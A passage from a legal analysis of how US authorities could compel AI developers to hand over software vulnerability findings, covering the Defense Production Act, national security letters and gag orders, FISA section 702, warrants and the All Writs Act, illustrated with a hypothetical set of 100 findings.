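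On this view, the statute is broad on purpose, because nobody drafting it in 1950 could have known what the next war would require. Baker, however, describes the allocation clause as the kind of language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". If he is right, the breadth was still deliberate, but it is weaker evidence of what Congress as a whole wanted.

Baker prefers the narrow view. He argues that if Congress had meant to make companies accept contracts for products they don't supply, it should have said so clearly. The priority clause also lets the president compel companies to accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests an order competing with other customers' orders for the same kind of product. And Title III offers loans, purchases and other incentives to companies that build new capacity, which Congress would have had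 less need for if the president could order companies to make new things. Rozenshtein adds that courts have become sceptical of officials who find vast powers in vague text, and that a demand gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product.

One episode from the pandemic gives the broad view limited support. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to require General Motors, a carmaker, to accept contracts for ventilators, and the government then placed a rated contract worth almost $490 million. But General Motors had already begun working voluntarily with a ventilator manufacturer and never challenged the order, so the episode is little help in predicting how a judge would rule if a company refused.

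Baker's reading of the priority power seems better, since the clause makes most sense as a rule about which contracts are filled first. The allocation clause is harder to read narrowly because its text has no similar link to the order of performance. A determined administration would therefore probably rely on allocation for an unusual demand, and would have to explain why a shortage justified it.

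### Ordering a developer to run a search

The easiest order to defend would be for a service the developer already offers, such as OpenAI's scans of customers' code or access to Anthropic's cyber models. An agency could place a rated order for either, and the developer would have to serve it ahead of other customers at the normal price. The agency's staff could then use the model to check open-source code or software the government runs, and would see the results like any other customer. Rozenshtein regards such priority access as well established and notes that officials regularly use it to buy software and IT services.

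The agency's position weakens as its order departs from the standard service. If it orders a scan of a commercial router whose maker hasn't agreed to the search, and the developer's regular terms require customers to have permission to test the software they scan, the developer could refuse because the agency won't meet those terms. The agency would answer that it wants the same scan on different code. This is very close to the February dispute, except that the term at issue is a permission requirement instead of a ban on surveillance.

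An agency might also want the developer's own researchers to search for flaws with a model the company hasn't released. The company could object that it doesn't offer this service, unless it does such work for other clients. If the model finds flaws but won't write exploits for them, the agency might order the company to train a version that does. That order would resemble the retraining demand, and it would be the weakest demand of all.

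A developer would struggle to refuse a rated order because of its cost, since the order is a purchase and the agency would pay. Delivery would be a bigger problem. A developer can't promise a set number of unknown vulnerabilities by a certain date, as a factory can with valves, because it can't know how many exist. A workable order would instead specify an amount of computing time or a body of code to scan.

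### Demands for information under section 705

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act, though the president has discretion in deciding whether it is. The Commerce Department uses this power to conduct compulsory surveys of industries that supply the military.

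Before issuing a subpoena, a competent official has to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government has to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Executive Order 13603, as reproduced in the U.S. Code, gives agencies the subpoena power only for certain functions, chiefly priorities, allocations and the expansion of production.

A company that receives a subpoena can send certified copies and keep the originals. If it refuses, the government has to apply to a federal district court, which holds a hearing before ordering compliance. The company can therefore put its objections to a judge before it hands anything over. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as ignoring a rated order.

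The section bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can face a fine or prison.

### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden used section 705 on AI developers in October 2023. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Until Commerce set its own technical threshold, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that few if any had then reached.

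The companies had to describe their training plans and security measures, say who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued testing standards, the order listed particular risks to report on, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them. The order's definition of a dual-use model also mentioned automated vulnerability discovery. So the federal government has already tried to use the act to learn how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

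In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the act to compel these reports. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have to say each quarter whether they planned to carry out a training run above the threshold or acquire a very large computing cluster within the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule.

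Republicans had called the duty an overreach, but no court ever ruled on it. Rozenshtein argues that Biden's use of the act makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the statute doesn't cover AI. That seems right, but the precedent is limited. Biden's order required developers to report on their own models, on the theory that the government needed reliable AI for the national defense and critical infrastructure, while a demand for findings would cover flaws in other people's products. Trump's revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a president could restore the reporting duty with another executive order.

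### Demanding findings that already exist

Title I is an awkward way for an agency to get Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws. Officials could try to treat a finding as a material, because the act's definition includes technical information "ancillary to the use of" a product. The company could answer that it doesn't supply findings to customers, or that it produces them only for its own use and has sold none in two years. Commerce could override both objections, but that would lead to the argument over unfamiliar products.

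Section 705 avoids most of this, because a finding is information in a company's records and the government doesn't have to treat its request as a purchase. But the information has to serve the administration of the act, and the act does not deal with patching software. Officials could say that they need to know which defense suppliers rely on flawed products before they decide where to place rated orders. That is a plausible reason to ask how many findings the company has, which products they affect and how severe they are. It is a much weaker reason to ask for the steps that reproduce each flaw, and weaker still for working exploits. A judge who took this limit on purpose seriously might order the company to provide the summary but not the reproduction steps or exploits.

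The government could argue in reply that protecting critical infrastructure is part of the national defense as Congress defined it, and that officials can't protect a system without knowing its specific flaws. But the statute ties section 705 to administering the act, and the definition of national defense only determines which programmes officials may support with powers found elsewhere in the act. If the definition alone were enough to justify using section 705, the government could collect almost any fact about the security of almost any business.

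If the agency won and obtained full findings, the developer would have less control over them than if it had volunteered them, because section 705 has no equivalent of the 2015 information-sharing act's limits on use. An intelligence agency that received them could seek to keep a flaw secret for use in espionage, subject to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

The confidentiality rule could lead a cautious agency to keep a dangerous flaw secret from the maker of the affected product. If the developer that found the flaw asks for confidential treatment, officials cannot disclose the information without a presidential determination, and telling the maker looks like a disclosure. The developer can prevent this by agreeing in advance that officials can tell makers. It can also warn them itself, since nothing in section 705 stops a company from sharing its own information or from announcing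 that it has received a demand.

### Ordering a developer to keep findings from others

The priority power wouldn't help officials much if they wanted a developer to tell nobody else about a flaw, perhaps because an intelligence agency was using it. The power governs whose order is filled first, so a developer could deliver a finding to the government on Monday and to the product's maker on Tuesday without violating the order. Officials could write a nondisclosure clause into the rated order, but the developer could refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published promises to report flaws to maintainers.

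The allocation power is the better candidate. The president may allocate on whatever conditions he considers necessary, and a directive can forbid a company to use a material or service in a particular way. The government would argue it was allocating the finding to itself. An undisclosed flaw is even scarce in a sense, because its value for espionage depends on how few people know of it.

The argument that the allocation power lets the government stop someone from reporting a flaw to the software's maker is strained. Allocation exists to divide up supplies that run out, such as copper, but the government keeps its knowledge of a flaw when the maker learns of it too. It would lose the chance to use the flaw against others once the maker patches it. If officials relied on the power to control civilian distribution, they would also have to find that the material was scarce and that they could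 not otherwise meet defense needs without hardship to the civilian market. Leaving that market's software unpatched would itself cause such hardship. The order would also ban speech, and courts treat speech bans with far more suspicion than orders about goods.

### How long the act lasts

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods. These provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend them until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 the annual defense authorisation act moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

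Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), has since moved the act's expiry date again, from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review (2026). The bill also gave the 2015 information-sharing act the same expiry date, so the main protection for companies that volunteer findings would lapse on the same day as the main power to compel them.

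By 3 December Congress had passed nothing further. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable, though leaders had not agreed on one. The White House suggested one that could run to 31 March, while the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred February. Any new stopgap would need its own clause for the Defense Production Act, as H.R. 6500 had, because funding agencies doesn't renew their expired powers. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), so a short extension would leave them to decide the act's future.

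A longer renewal might narrow Title I. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the act to 30 September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict presidents, and it probably would for rated orders in general. It might make little difference for software flaws, because President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015 and his successors have kept renewing it. The bill had no Senate companion in mid-August.

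If the act lapsed, four sections would survive because the sunset clause exempts them. Section 707 protects companies that obeyed an order. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Developers could in principle use it to coordinate patching if the 2015 act's antitrust exemption ended, but an agreement needs public notice and a finding by the attorney general, so it wouldn't be an immediate replacement. Of the other two sections, one restricts wage and price controls and chemical and biological weapons work, and the other provides for the review of foreign investment.

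If the act lapsed, Title I would end and officials could place no new rated orders under it. An order that a developer had already accepted would probably still bind it as a contract, because the act preserves contracts made before the expiry date. It is less clear whether section 705 would survive. The sunset clause doesn't exempt it, but its own text lets the president demand information while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. Even if the longer period applies, a demand must serve the enforcement or administration of the act. That requirement would fit an inquiry into how a company had handled an earlier order much better than a new request for vulnerabilities.

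As a fallback for some military purchases, a provision of the Selective Service Act lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. Congress wrote the provision for factories and mines, and a search of civilian software for flaws is neither an article nor exclusively for military use.

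### The 100 findings

The government would most naturally use a section 705 demand to get the 60 open-source findings in the example. The developer owns the records, and it would be hard for it to resist a request for the project names and the severity of the flaws if officials could tie the request to defense suppliers. If the developer had already sent these findings to Gold Eagle, the government would struggle to show that no federal agency had adequate data. An agency could also avoid this dispute by placing a rated order for an ordinary scanning service and searching the public code itself, though it might not find all 60 flaws.

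The 20 flaws in commercial products are under embargo. Section 707 should protect the developer from damages if an order requires it to break the embargo. The protection covers only compliance, so the developer would be unwise to hand over more than the order requires. It would also want to tell the makers about the demand immediately, since they might want to patch the flaws before more officials learn of them. The agency has less need of these findings to get the flaws fixed, because the makers already know about them.

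The 15 findings in customers' stored sessions would be the hardest to obtain. Section 705 covers any person's records, so it could in theory reach the developer's copies. But the developer would have to read customers' private source code to learn which sessions contain a flaw, and it could object that this would be a new investigation of its customers, well beyond producing its own records. Other federal law also limits what a company may reveal from communications it stores for customers. An agency that knew which customer had the finding would do better to subpoena that customer, who can also fix the code.

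For the five flaws that government testers found, officials would need the act only to stop the developer from warning the products' makers. The only basis for that in Title I is the strained allocation theory, so officials would do better to rely on the nondisclosure terms in the early-access agreement.

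## What can national security letters obtain, and whom can they silence?

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records without a judge's approval. These letters normally come with a gag order, which legally bars the recipient from revealing that the letter arrived. By contrast, a developer that receives a demand under the Defense Production Act can usually announce it.

Officials seeking information about software flaws would get little from these letters. The FBI can use a letter to learn who a developer's customer is, but not what the customer found, and a developer under a gag can still report flaws to the people who can fix them. To read the contents of a customer's account without a warrant, the government would need section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets it target only foreigners outside the United States.

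### Who can send a letter

Five provisions of federal law authorise national security letters. Four concern bank records, credit reports, and the finances and travel of government employees with security clearances. The fifth, 18 U.S.C. 2709, applies to communications companies. Congress enacted it in 1986 as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

Section 2709 of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, allows a letter to be signed by the FBI director or by an official the director designates, who must rank at least as high as a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. An investigation of an American may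 not be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects.

This purpose is narrower than the national defense purpose in the Defense Production Act. The FBI couldn't send a letter to help patch the power grid or to get software flaws for another agency's spying. It could send one if it suspected that a foreign intelligence service was using a developer's model to look for ways into American networks.

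A letter must also name a particular person, entity, telephone number or account. Congress added this rule in 2015 to stop the FBI from collecting records in bulk. An agent therefore has to start with a name, email address or account number, and can't ask a developer for a list of every customer who scanned code for vulnerabilities last month.

### What the FBI can ask for

Section 2709(b) lets the FBI request a customer's name, address, length of service and toll billing records (a phone company's records of the calls a customer made). Section 2709(a) creates some uncertainty because it also tells providers to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", which the FBI used to interpret broadly to include such things as email logs. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies follow, concluded that the FBI could demand only the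 four kinds of record in section 2709(b) and close equivalents for services other than the telephone. In 2016 a Senate proposal to add email and browsing records won 58 of the 60 votes it needed.

None of this includes what a customer wrote or received. Federal law defines the contents of a communication as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", which covers almost all of a finding. It also covers the customer's source code and instructions to the model, and probably the title of a saved session if it names the flawed product. Investigators generally need a warrant to make a developer hand over stored content like this.

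The FBI can't use a national security letter to obtain a developer's own findings, such as a backlog of unreported flaws in open-source code, because they aren't records about a customer.

Billing records are harder to categorize. AI developers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so an invoice could show that a customer used a cybersecurity model heavily for two weeks in March. The FBI could argue that such an invoice is the modern equivalent of a phone bill. The developer could answer that a toll record shows one person calling another, while the invoice shows only how much computing a customer bought.

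Until 2020 the government had another secret power that it might have used to obtain a finding. Title V of FISA, as the USA PATRIOT Act expanded it in 2001, let officials ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to order any business to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation. The expanded version expired on 15 March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun and offences that began before that date. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, the government can use Title V in newer cases only for records held by hotels, storage facilities, vehicle rental companies and carriers such as airlines. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts three Title V orders in 2025, all under the old version.

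### Is an AI developer a covered provider?

Section 2709 binds only a "wire or electronic communication service provider". Under the 1986 act, an electronic communication service is one that lets its users send or receive communications, as a phone or email company does. Section 2709 doesn't mention remote computing services, the act's separate category for companies that store or process data for the public.

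A developer that scans a customer's code looks more like a remote computing service, since the customer sends data to the developer's computers for processing. Courts have declined to treat airlines and online shops as communication providers just because customers contact them through a website. The FBI would have a stronger case where an AI product lets people hold group chats or has an agent send email for them, because its users then communicate with other people through the service. The same company could be a covered provider for its group chats but not its code scans. No published court decision appears to settle when an AI developer is a covered provider.

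AI developers may never contest whether the law on national security letters covers them. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell the public that the government can use the letters to request limited information about a user's identity. In saying this they don't admit that the law binds them, but a company might well hand over a name and address instead of litigating in secret. Whether the law covers developers also makes little difference for vulnerability findings, since even a covered provider doesn't have to surrender content in response to a letter.

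### How the gag works

The FBI can bar a company that receives a letter, and the company's employees, from revealing to anyone that the FBI has sought or obtained the records. It can do so only if it certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations, or endanger someone's life or safety, and tells the company that it can go to court. The company and its employees can still tell a lawyer and the people whose help they need to comply, who must also keep the secret, and the FBI can permit them to tell others.

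The recipient can challenge the demand itself under 18 U.S.C. 3511, *Judicial review of requests for information*, by asking a federal district court to change or cancel it if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". A developer could use this route to argue that it isn't a covered provider or that its invoices aren't toll records. If the recipient refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to.

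Challenging the gag is easier for the recipient, which only has to notify the government that it wants a judge to review it. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order, and the company must stay silent in the meantime. A senior official has to give the judge specific facts about the likely harm. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3511*, the judge may read classified papers in private and must order secrecy if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure could cause one of the listed harms. This standard is easy to meet, and the company usually has to argue against evidence it can't see.

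In 2015 Congress told the attorney general to adopt procedures for reviewing old gags. Under those procedures, the FBI must review a gag three years after opening the full investigation and again when the investigation closes, and must lift the gag unless an official finds that the danger remains. No review is scheduled between those dates, so a gag in an investigation that stays open for 15 years could go 12 years without one.

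Breaking a gag is a crime only if the person knew of the ban and intended to obstruct an investigation or court case. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company that breaks a gag ordered by a judge also risks punishment for contempt of court.

The gag covers the FBI's demand, not everything the developer knows about the customer. As long as it didn't mention the letter, the developer could still tell a browser's maker about a flaw it had already found, or warn the customer about a flaw in the customer's own code.

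### What the courts have held

Much of the present procedure comes from a lawsuit by Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. The FBI sent him a national security letter in 2004, and he sued as John Doe because the gag barred him from identifying himself as a recipient. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*, Judge Newman (2008) wrote for the federal appeals court there, which let the gag provision stand but read it narrowly, requiring a good reason to expect harm connected to a terrorism or spying investigation. The court struck down a rule that made judges treat the FBI's certification of harm as conclusive, and held that the government, not the recipient, must start the court case and carry the burden of proof.

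The court suggested a way to do this without a lawsuit over every letter, and Congress later adopted a version of it as the notice procedure. The lower court tried the approach on Merrill's gag. It heard the government in private and upheld the gag, but let Merrill have an unclassified summary of the government's reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2009). By then the FBI had withdrawn its demand for the records. A judge lifted the last of the gag in 2015, and Merrill said the FBI had sought records of a customer's online purchases and the internet addresses of people the customer had corresponded with.

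The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare brought a second challenge. In 2013 a federal judge in California ruled for a recipient and barred the FBI from issuing any more letters to communications providers or enforcing their gags. She suspended her order during the appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2014), and Congress amended the law before the appeals court decided. The service also reported that a presidential review group had recommended that judges approve letters in advance. Congress instead changed how courts review gags, banned the use of letters for bulk collection and let companies publish some figures, according to the service.

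In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the amended law in *In re National Security Letter*. It agreed with the companies that a gag restricts speech based on its content, so the law must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. But it held that the law passes, because national security is a compelling interest and the FBI has to justify each gag separately. The companies objected that the FBI's review procedures could leave a gag in place indefinitely, but the court replied that a judge can require the government to periodically justify it again.

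In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), Twitter wanted to publish the exact number of letters and surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013, and the FBI objected. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the government, accepting that precise counts could show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching. It also compared this kind of restriction to grand jury secrecy and held that it doesn't need the special court procedures that *Doe* had required for gags. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. OpenJurist's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* lists the case as the most recent decision to apply section 2709.

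These rulings would give the government only weak support for silencing a developer about a vulnerability. CREDO, Cloudflare and Twitter wanted to reveal things they knew only because the government had contacted them, whereas a developer knows about a flaw because its own model found it. The grand jury comparison helps the developer, since the Supreme Court held in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990) that Florida could not stop a reporter from publishing what he had known before he testified. Whether another law could justify silencing the developer depends on the rules against prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published.

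### How many letters the FBI sends

The FBI issued 8,865 letters containing 29,203 requests for information in 2025, according to ODNI. An earlier ODNI report gave 10,854 letters and 37,267 requests for 2024, so both figures fell by about a fifth. A letter that asks one company about three email addresses counts as three requests, and the FBI often sends several letters about the same person, so the number of people under investigation is much smaller. ODNI doesn't break the figures down by type of company.

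The developers publish their own figures on government requests, with more detail on ordinary police requests than on secret ones. The table draws on OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

| Type of request, July–December 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Account information (such as names and payment details) | 224 | 20 |
| Content | 75 | 2 |
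| Emergency | 10 | 0 |
| National security letters and FISA demands | 0–249 | Not yet published |

Anthropic reports national security demands once a year, after a year's delay. It reported between 0 and 99 for 2024, and an earlier edition of its *Government Requests Report* gives the same range for 2023. Since 2015, the law has let companies publish totals in broad bands, with narrower bands for companies that accept a longer delay. Both of Anthropic's ranges start at zero, so an outsider can't tell whether it received a national security letter in either year.

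Police requests for AI users' data are growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 requests for account information and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in the previous six months. Anthropic says it encourages agencies to ask the customer directly where possible.

### Section 702 and foreign customers

Section 702 covers the contents of communications, which national security letters can't obtain. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court certifications describing the categories of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The court reviews these certifications and the rules for choosing targets, but it doesn't approve individual targets. Officials then send American providers written orders, called directives, to hand over the targets' communications in secret.

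The government pays providers for this help and protects them from lawsuits over it. A provider that objects can petition the surveillance court. Yahoo challenged directives issued under a 2007 predecessor of section 702. The government sought fines of $250,000 a day for Yahoo's refusal to comply, and the company lost the case.

A section 702 target must be a foreigner whom officials reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before, according to ODNI. Officials may not target a foreigner as a pretext for collecting a particular American's communications, though they do collect what Americans send to targets. Agencies already use section 702 in cybersecurity work. The number of American identities that the NSA disclosed to other agencies on request nearly doubled, to 24,487. ODNI attributed the increase to a single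 report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure.

AI developers fit this law much better than they fit section 2709. FISA's definition of a provider has long included remote computing services, so a company that runs a model on customers' files and stores the results would probably qualify. Congress widened the definition in 2024, after the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company, reportedly a data centre operator, fell outside it. It now covers any service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to carry or store communications, with exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

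Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden warned that the change could let the government enlist almost any business with access to a router. The Justice Department promised the Senate that it would apply the change only to the type of company in the court case, but the statute doesn't include that limit. Under the new definition, the government could send a directive to a data centre that rents computers to an AI developer, and the developer might never learn of it.

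### Section 702 after its lapse

The 2024 law set section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Congress postponed the deadline twice, then let the section lapse on 12 June, a day after the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats had objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence.

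Collection continued after the law lapsed because the surveillance court had renewed the certifications on 17 March for a year, and the law lets the government keep collecting until they expire. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that companies would still have to hand over data and that people on all sides of the debate expected any court challenge to fail. But Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, said it was "not a certainty" that the certifications would hold (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). Some telephone companies had warned in the spring that they might stop collecting if the law lapsed (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had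 caused no substantial decline in collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

An AI developer might have a better argument for refusing a directive than a phone company that has received them for years. The law clearly keeps old certifications in force, but a developer that received no directive before 12 June could argue that no statute now authorises a first one. The government would answer, in a secret court, that the power to direct providers comes with the certification.

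Congress has until about 17 March 2027 to renew section 702 before collection must stop. The House voted in April to renew it until 2029, but the Senate refused in June to take up the bill. Some supporters now want to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, while civil liberties groups want a separate vote on requiring a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' information. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Neither proposal would stop the government from collecting a foreign customer's data.

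### The 15 customer findings

Suppose the 15 findings in customers' accounts all belong to one American company that makes control equipment for water plants. The FBI suspects that a foreign spy service has taken over an employee's account with the AI developer. Agents have the employee's email address, so they can identify the account in a letter.

If the developer complies, the FBI learns the account holder's name and address and when the account opened. If the developer also accepts that its invoices count as billing records, the FBI may learn that the account's use of a cybersecurity model jumped in October. An agent who knows what the company makes could guess that somebody was searching water-plant software for flaws. But the FBI wouldn't learn from the letter which product the person searched or whether the search found anything. A two-week search that found 15 flaws could produce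 the same invoice as one that found none.

The gag would harm the customer more than the disclosure would. Anthropic says it tells users about government requests for their data unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. Under a gag, the developer couldn't tell the equipment maker that the FBI was asking about the maker's employee, so the maker might leave the account open to the spies. The developer could reduce the risk by locking the account for its own security reasons without mentioning the letter, though it would be wise to consult the FBI first.

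If the customer were instead a foreign state-owned company, the government could use section 702 to obtain the entire session, including the source code, the instructions to the model and all 15 findings. It would need a foreign intelligence purpose that fits one of the court-approved categories. The government could show this easily for a foreign ministry or an arms maker, but less easily for a private retailer checking its own website. If an agency learned of a zero-day this way, officials could decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to keep it secret.

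The American equipment maker isn't a lawful target under section 702. To read its findings, the FBI could ask the company for them, which would also alert it to the suspected intrusion, or use the details from the letter to apply for a warrant.

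## Can the government seize findings with a warrant, a court order or by paying for them?

Warrants are for investigating crimes, and most vulnerability research isn't a crime. The FBI could probably get a warrant for the equipment maker's account, because it suspects that spies are using it, but it couldn't get one for a developer's backlog of open-source flaws just because the flaws are dangerous. Courts can also order outsiders to help agents carry out a warrant. Apple fought two such orders in 2016, and neither case produced a ruling that binds other courts. The Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays, but no current statute clearly authorises it to take a vulnerability finding. If Congress passed one, the government could owe nothing or millions of dollars for a single flaw, depending on who owned the finding and what officials did with it.

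### Warrants and subpoenas

To get a search warrant, agents must persuade a judge that they have probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe they will find evidence of a crime, illegal goods or tools used in a crime. The owner of the place doesn't have to be a suspect. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office for photographs of people who had attacked officers. Agents could therefore search an innocent AI developer's servers, but only for material connected to a crime.

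Lawful research rarely gives investigators the crime they need for a warrant. The main federal hacking law punishes people who access computers without permission, and nobody needs permission to examine open-source code on their own machines. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A warrant is more likely if attackers are already using a flaw. If criminals broke into a hospital through one of the 60 open-source flaws in the example, the developer's record of that flaw could help investigators explain the break-in, and a judge might issue a warrant for it. That warrant wouldn't cover the other 59 flaws, because a warrant has to describe what agents are looking for.

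A developer that publishes its research might also have an objection under the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which Congress passed in response to the newspaper case. The act generally bars agents from seizing the notes and drafts of people who are preparing something for the public, unless those people are suspects. It covers newspapers, books, broadcasts and "similar" forms of communication, but whether that includes security advisories is an open question.

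Prosecutors can get documents more easily with a grand jury subpoena than with a warrant. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges, and it can demand records without probable cause. Under a 1991 Supreme Court ruling, a company that calls the demand irrelevant has to show there is no reasonable possibility that the records would help the investigation. Prosecutors still need a criminal investigation, and they may not use a grand jury mainly to collect information for patching or spying. Once they have obtained a finding for a proper reason, grand jury secrecy rules let them pass foreign intelligence to other agencies. Those rules generally don't bind the company that received the subpoena, so it can still warn the product's maker.

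Customers' sessions have extra protection. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires the government to get a warrant before it can make a communications provider hand over the contents of messages stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for files held by a remote computing service, it allows a subpoena or a lesser court order if officials notify the customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email of any age, and prosecutors have generally sought warrants for content since.

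To get a warrant for the equipment maker's 15 findings, agents could argue that the account holds evidence of hacking or economic espionage, and the warrant could cover the whole session. If the customer had only been checking its own code, the agents would have no grounds for a warrant.

### Apple and the All Writs Act

A warrant lets agents search, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to help them. To compel help, prosecutors have relied on the All Writs Act, part of the 1789 law that set up the federal courts. It lets a judge issue an order that aids the court's jurisdiction, is necessary or appropriate, and is "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the Supreme Court approved an order that made a New York telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspected gamblers dialled. Judges drew three factors to weigh from that case: how closely the company is connected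 to the matter, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs its help.

Apple's first case concerned an iPhone that drug agents had seized from Jun Feng, a suspect in a New York methamphetamine investigation. The agents had a warrant but couldn't get past the passcode. Apple had helped in at least 70 earlier cases and told the agents it would unlock this phone too if a court lawfully ordered it to. The judge invited Apple to comment before he ruled, and Apple objected to the order.

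Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to issue the order on 29 February 2016. He explained in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016) that Congress had already decided which companies must help with electronic surveillance. A 1994 law places duties on telephone carriers but exempts "information services", a category that he thought easily included Apple. Congress had since considered broader duties but not adopted them, and Orenstein concluded that the executive couldn't use a law from 1789 to obtain a power that Congress had declined to give. He pointed out that on the day the government applied for the order, the FBI's director told the Senate that the administration wasn't seeking new legislation.

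Orenstein added that he would have refused even if the act applied. The telephone company in the 1977 case was a regulated utility whose own lines the gamblers were using, while Apple had only sold Feng a phone. The telephone company also already used the recording devices for its own purposes, whereas Apple never bypassed its customers' passcodes in its ordinary business and feared losing their trust if it did. The government also hadn't proved that it needed Apple, because in July 2015 it had told a court in another case that Homeland Security had software to get around iPhone passcodes. At the hearing, the government never directly answered Orenstein's question about whether its theory would let a court force a drug maker with a moral objection to supply drugs for executions.

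Two weeks earlier, a magistrate judge in California had ruled the other way without hearing from Apple. The phone belonged to the employer of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable the feature that erased the phone after repeated wrong passcode guesses, let the FBI enter guesses electronically, and remove the software delays between guesses. It suggested that Apple write a file that would run only on that phone, and gave the company five business days to object.

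The U.S. Department of Justice claimed in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help. Five weeks later the government asked to postpone the hearing because an outside party might be able to open the phone. The government got into the phone within a week, and the judge cancelled her order on 29 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. In the New York case the government appealed, then withdrew in April after someone gave it the passcode. No appeals court decided whether either judge was right.

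### Ordering a developer to find a way in

An agency couldn't use the All Writs Act to make a developer search power-grid software for flaws, because there would be no warrant or lawsuit for the order to aid. The Act might apply if the FBI had a warrant to search a locked phone it had seized and asked a court to make an AI developer run its best cyber model on the phone's operating system until the model found a way in.

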